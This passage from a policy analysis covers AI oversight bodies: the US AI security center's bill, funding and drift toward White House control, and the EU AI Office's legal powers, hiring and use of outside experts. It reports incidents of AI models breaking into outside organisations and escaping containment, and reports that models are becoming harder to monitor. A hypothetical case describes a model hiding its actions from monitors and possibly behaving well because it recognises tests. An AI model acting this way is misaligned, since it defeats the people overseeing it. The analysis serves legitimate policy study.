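Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called its funding "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew that amendment and another that would have removed the cap on experts, conceding that nobody yet knew how much money or how many people the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more funding but did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

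The House Science Committee then approved the bill 29 to 0. The committee had added work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and tracking of AI systems that do AI research, but it added no money for any of this.

The bill would leave testing voluntary and give the center no power to make or enforce rules. The center could publish a developer's information only with the developer's consent, and no government body could use the information to regulate the activity it concerned. Companies would share more freely on those terms. But Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to examine evidence to decide whether development should go ahead. Under this bill, if a company gave the center proof of a serious danger, no regulator could use that proof as grounds to act.

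In early August, the bill tracker Modern Action still listed the committee vote as the bill's latest action. By mid-September, no vote on AI regulation was likely soon, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Obernolte has also drafted a broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would put the center into law and override many state AI laws. Overriding state laws will lose the bill some support.

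The Trump administration has asked for more than the House bill would allow. Gates and Szakal report that its budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million. At the British cost per person, that would support about 70 staff. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs by $115 million, to $729 million, so the center would grow while NIST, whose measurement experts it might want to consult, would shrink.

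Support for a bigger budget is unusually broad. In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organizations, including a software trade association and the AI Policy Network, asked House appropriators for an increase. OpenAI has also asked for one. A sum of $100 million is about an eighth of 1 percent of the $81 billion that the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends for the departments and agencies it covers.

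On November 23, almost two months into the fiscal year, Congress had still not settled its 2027 appropriations, according to *Coons* (Beinart, 2026). The center's problem seems to be that few politicians treat a larger budget as urgent, more than that they oppose one.

### Who the center answers to

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

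Meanwhile, the center stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars and publish the results. Some AI findings should stay secret, such as a working method for attacking a power grid, but the center could withhold those details and still publish its overall judgment. If it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed, failed or was never tested.

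In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The three would work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and the need to bring the center's leaders closer to decisions about AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

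Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to do this work. This fear has a specific basis, because Cairncross's office asked companies to keep new models from the British institute. Under the October plan, some of the people who judge how dangerous a model is would report to officials who also have a stake in who gets it and when.

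The Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar conflict. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split it because critics thought it favored promotion over safety. NIST's plans for the center already combine testing with the goal of American "marketplace dominance," so some of this tension predates any move to the White House.

Others expect the center to gain influence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. Their argument about influence is reasonable, because an agency that cannot block a model has to persuade someone who can affect its release, and this year that has often been the White House. AISI also works under politicians, and the British public learned of its warning about AI research because the prime minister chose to publish it. The argument about money is weaker, because the White House had already asked for $28 million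 before the October plan and Congress has not provided it.

The House bill would provide some of this influence while keeping the staff at NIST. The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and would take part in White House discussions of AI policy. But the bill as drafted sets no fixed term for the director and no limits on dismissal. It also lets the director decide whether to publish an evaluation, so an administration that disliked the decision could appoint a new director.

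## The EU AI Office: legal powers and bought-in expertise

The European Commission has the legal authority over frontier companies that the British and American bodies lack. Its AI Office, founded in 2024 inside the department for digital policy, enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, including American companies that sell in Europe. The Office employs few people who can examine such a model, so the Act lets it appoint outsiders to do it.

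### What the Office can demand

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office's powers escalate through three articles of the Act. Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and other information from a developer. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the documents leave doubts or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under Article 93, it can order a company to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

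Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, that is $1.5 billion. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds documents or refuses access to its model, so a company can't lower its maximum fine by hiding a breach.

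The rules entitle officials to more access than AISI has obtained by asking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request a model's weights and source code, along with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can make the company switch off logging so that it cannot watch the test. If the danger is urgent, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on an initial finding that the company has probably broken the law.

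### Four months of enforcement

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, as planned. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports, but did not change the date for general-purpose models. It also expanded the Office's responsibilities, which now include supervising AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

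Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office documents after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and an Anthropic model got into three outside organizations in a similar incident. The Office found the documents insufficient and used its formal powers, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

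By November the Commission was asking both companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

A Commission spokesman said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far, the Commission has announced only requests for information, with no compulsory evaluation, recall or fine. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal compliance talks the Office's "first tool of choice." Such talks are a sensible first step for a new regulator and the cheapest one available.

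The Act may not cover the incidents that prompted the questions. It generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the two companies' tests. The scientists who met at Oxford in 2023 considered it essential that developers prove safety during training too, but a broad reading of the exemption would put that stage outside the law. The Commission has some grounds to argue that the Act still applies. Developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and a containment failure in one test may show that a company's precautions for models already on sale are inadequate.

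### A small office with slow hiring

In July 2026 the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). By comparison, AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

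The Office has missed its hiring target. In the autumn of 2025 it had about 125 staff and planned to hire 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Seven months after that deadline, it was still 15 short. The Center for Future Generations put the Office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half of what AISI started with.

The AI Office's next expansion depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 contract posts. Technologists, lawyers and operations specialists would be hired at grade FG IV, and paralegals at grade FG III. Contracts last one year at first and can be extended to a total of six years. Applicants must be EU citizens, be able to work in two EU languages and pass the standard staff test.

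Pay is another obstacle. Transformer reports that jobs the Office advertised in 2025 paid between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told the publication that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI. Unlike AISI, the Commission cannot easily pay technical staff above its normal scales. At least two of the Office's staff left for AISI in 2025.

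The senior scientific posts took longest to fill. The safety unit had no head from the Office's founding until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel urged the Commission to look outside its own ranks, arguing that a weak appointment would make it harder to attract other scientists. The Commission eventually chose an outsider, Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, and the university announced his appointment as enforcement was beginning (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

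Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in late 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people between them. Even if the Commission fills all 40 new posts, the two units will have about 110. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The safety-case reviews in the US example would need about 48 specialists, ten more than the safety unit employs, not counting staff to investigate incidents.

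Researchers and legislators also object to the Office's reliance on what companies tell it. In an open letter described by Uuk, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to independently check claims about computing power and test results. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organization, suggested to Soares that the Office concentrate its few staff on the handful of companies with the most capable models.

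### Borrowing experts

The Act gives the Office three ways to obtain outside expertise. One is to consult the scientific panel, 60 experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. Panel members serve 24-month terms, according to the University of Cambridge, which has several researchers on the panel. Under *Article 68*, members must be independent of every AI developer. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

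The Office can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, either from the panel or from a list it draws up after a public call. It can buy evaluations through ordinary public procurement too. In 2025 the Commission put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, divided into lots by type of risk.

A hypothetical case shows how much of the work these experts could take over. A software firm that builds on a frontier model complains to the Office that the model sometimes conceals its actions from the developer's monitoring tools. An official first needs specialist judgment to decide whether this is a bug or a possible systemic risk, although the panel can help.

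The Office then sends an Article 91 request. A lawyer can write most of it, but a specialist has to choose the questions. The Office will probably get a polished summary if it asks for "safety evaluations," but it may learn what happened if it asks for the logs of every test in which the monitor missed something and the model version used in each. A specialist also has to decide whether the reply is complete.

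If it is not, the Commission can order access to the model. Its decision must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline. Testers using the ordinary programming interface would see what customers see, but they might need the model's internal state to find out why it hid an action. If officials request the wrong kind of access, the testers cannot answer the question.

The Office next picks an evaluator, whose competence, security and independence it must assess. The developer may object to the choice. The evaluator can then design and run the tests with little help from officials.

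Suppose the evaluator reports that the model evaded the monitor in 3 of 200 attempts. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day and the tests were typical of those tasks, it would evade the monitor 15,000 times a day. But testers usually choose situations likely to provoke bad behavior, so the rate in ordinary use may be far lower. It could also be higher, if the model behaved well in some tests because it recognized them as tests. The Office has to judge which is more likely, and whether the evasions could cause serious harm.

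The company might offer to install a better monitor. Before accepting this as a binding commitment, officials would need to judge whether the new monitor would catch what the old one missed. If the Commission wants to impose a fine instead, it must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can run to 50 pages plus annexes, and the company's outside technical experts can examine the Commission's file. Officials have to answer the experts' objections well enough to defend the decision in court.

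The last decision is political as well as technical. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump warned the EU of "a very big price," as Soares reports. A commissioner defending a fine against such pressure will want the Office's own staff to confirm that the evidence is sound.

### Could others do the work instead?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, go much further than the AI Act in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They propose that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The idea is attractive for an agency that takes months to hire an engineer, because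 private regulators could pay engineers market salaries and change their techniques without new legislation.

Companies would choose their regulator, as American savings lenders could before 2008, and could pick a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark recognize this danger and want governments to oversee the private regulators and withdraw licenses from those that fail. But a government can measure failure easily only when accidents are common. If the required outcome is "no AI-assisted pandemic," a careless regulator and a careful one may have identical records for years. The licensing agency would have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes much the same expertise as judging the models.

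Third-party auditors would have a narrower job, checking a company's systems or claims against rules written by the government. They can work for several companies and countries, building experience that no single agency has. But the company being audited usually pays them. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. After Enron collapsed, Congress set up a public board to inspect auditors.

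In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine industries to work out how governments should divide AI auditing between public bodies and private firms. They would have private firms, under public supervision, audit company governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access to a model. Public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internals, because the information is sensitive and the companies' claims are expensive to verify. They estimate that this could require hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the EU. Private auditors would therefore reduce the Office's workload, but a staff of 38 safety specialists would still look too small.

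In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried working more closely with outside evaluators. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with an arrangement covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

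Assessors inside a company can see how it uses unreleased models, the area where the AI Act may be weakest, and can notice a problem while there is still time to fix it. Anthropic compares its METR assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for a public authority that can order the bank to change. METR can publish a warning but cannot make Anthropic act on it, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

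The Commission might learn more from these assessors' work than readers of the published reports can, because it could use Article 91 to request material that a company had redacted, at least where the material concerned the company's duties under the Act. An official would then have to judge whether the redacted passages changed the report's conclusion.

The Commission would find it harder to hire the same assessors for an official evaluation. It must consider any contract an expert has had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months, and any staff or resources they share. METR and the other embedded assessors may therefore struggle to show the independence that the Act requires. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and the companies are now giving some of the best of them a reason to maintain close ties.

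Panel members do not have this problem, but they will sometimes disagree with each other. If one expert wants to withdraw a model and another thinks a new monitor is enough, the Office has to choose between them, and sometimes it should overrule both. If it followed Touzet's advice and watched only six companies, its safety unit would have about six people per company to cover every risk from biology to loss of control.
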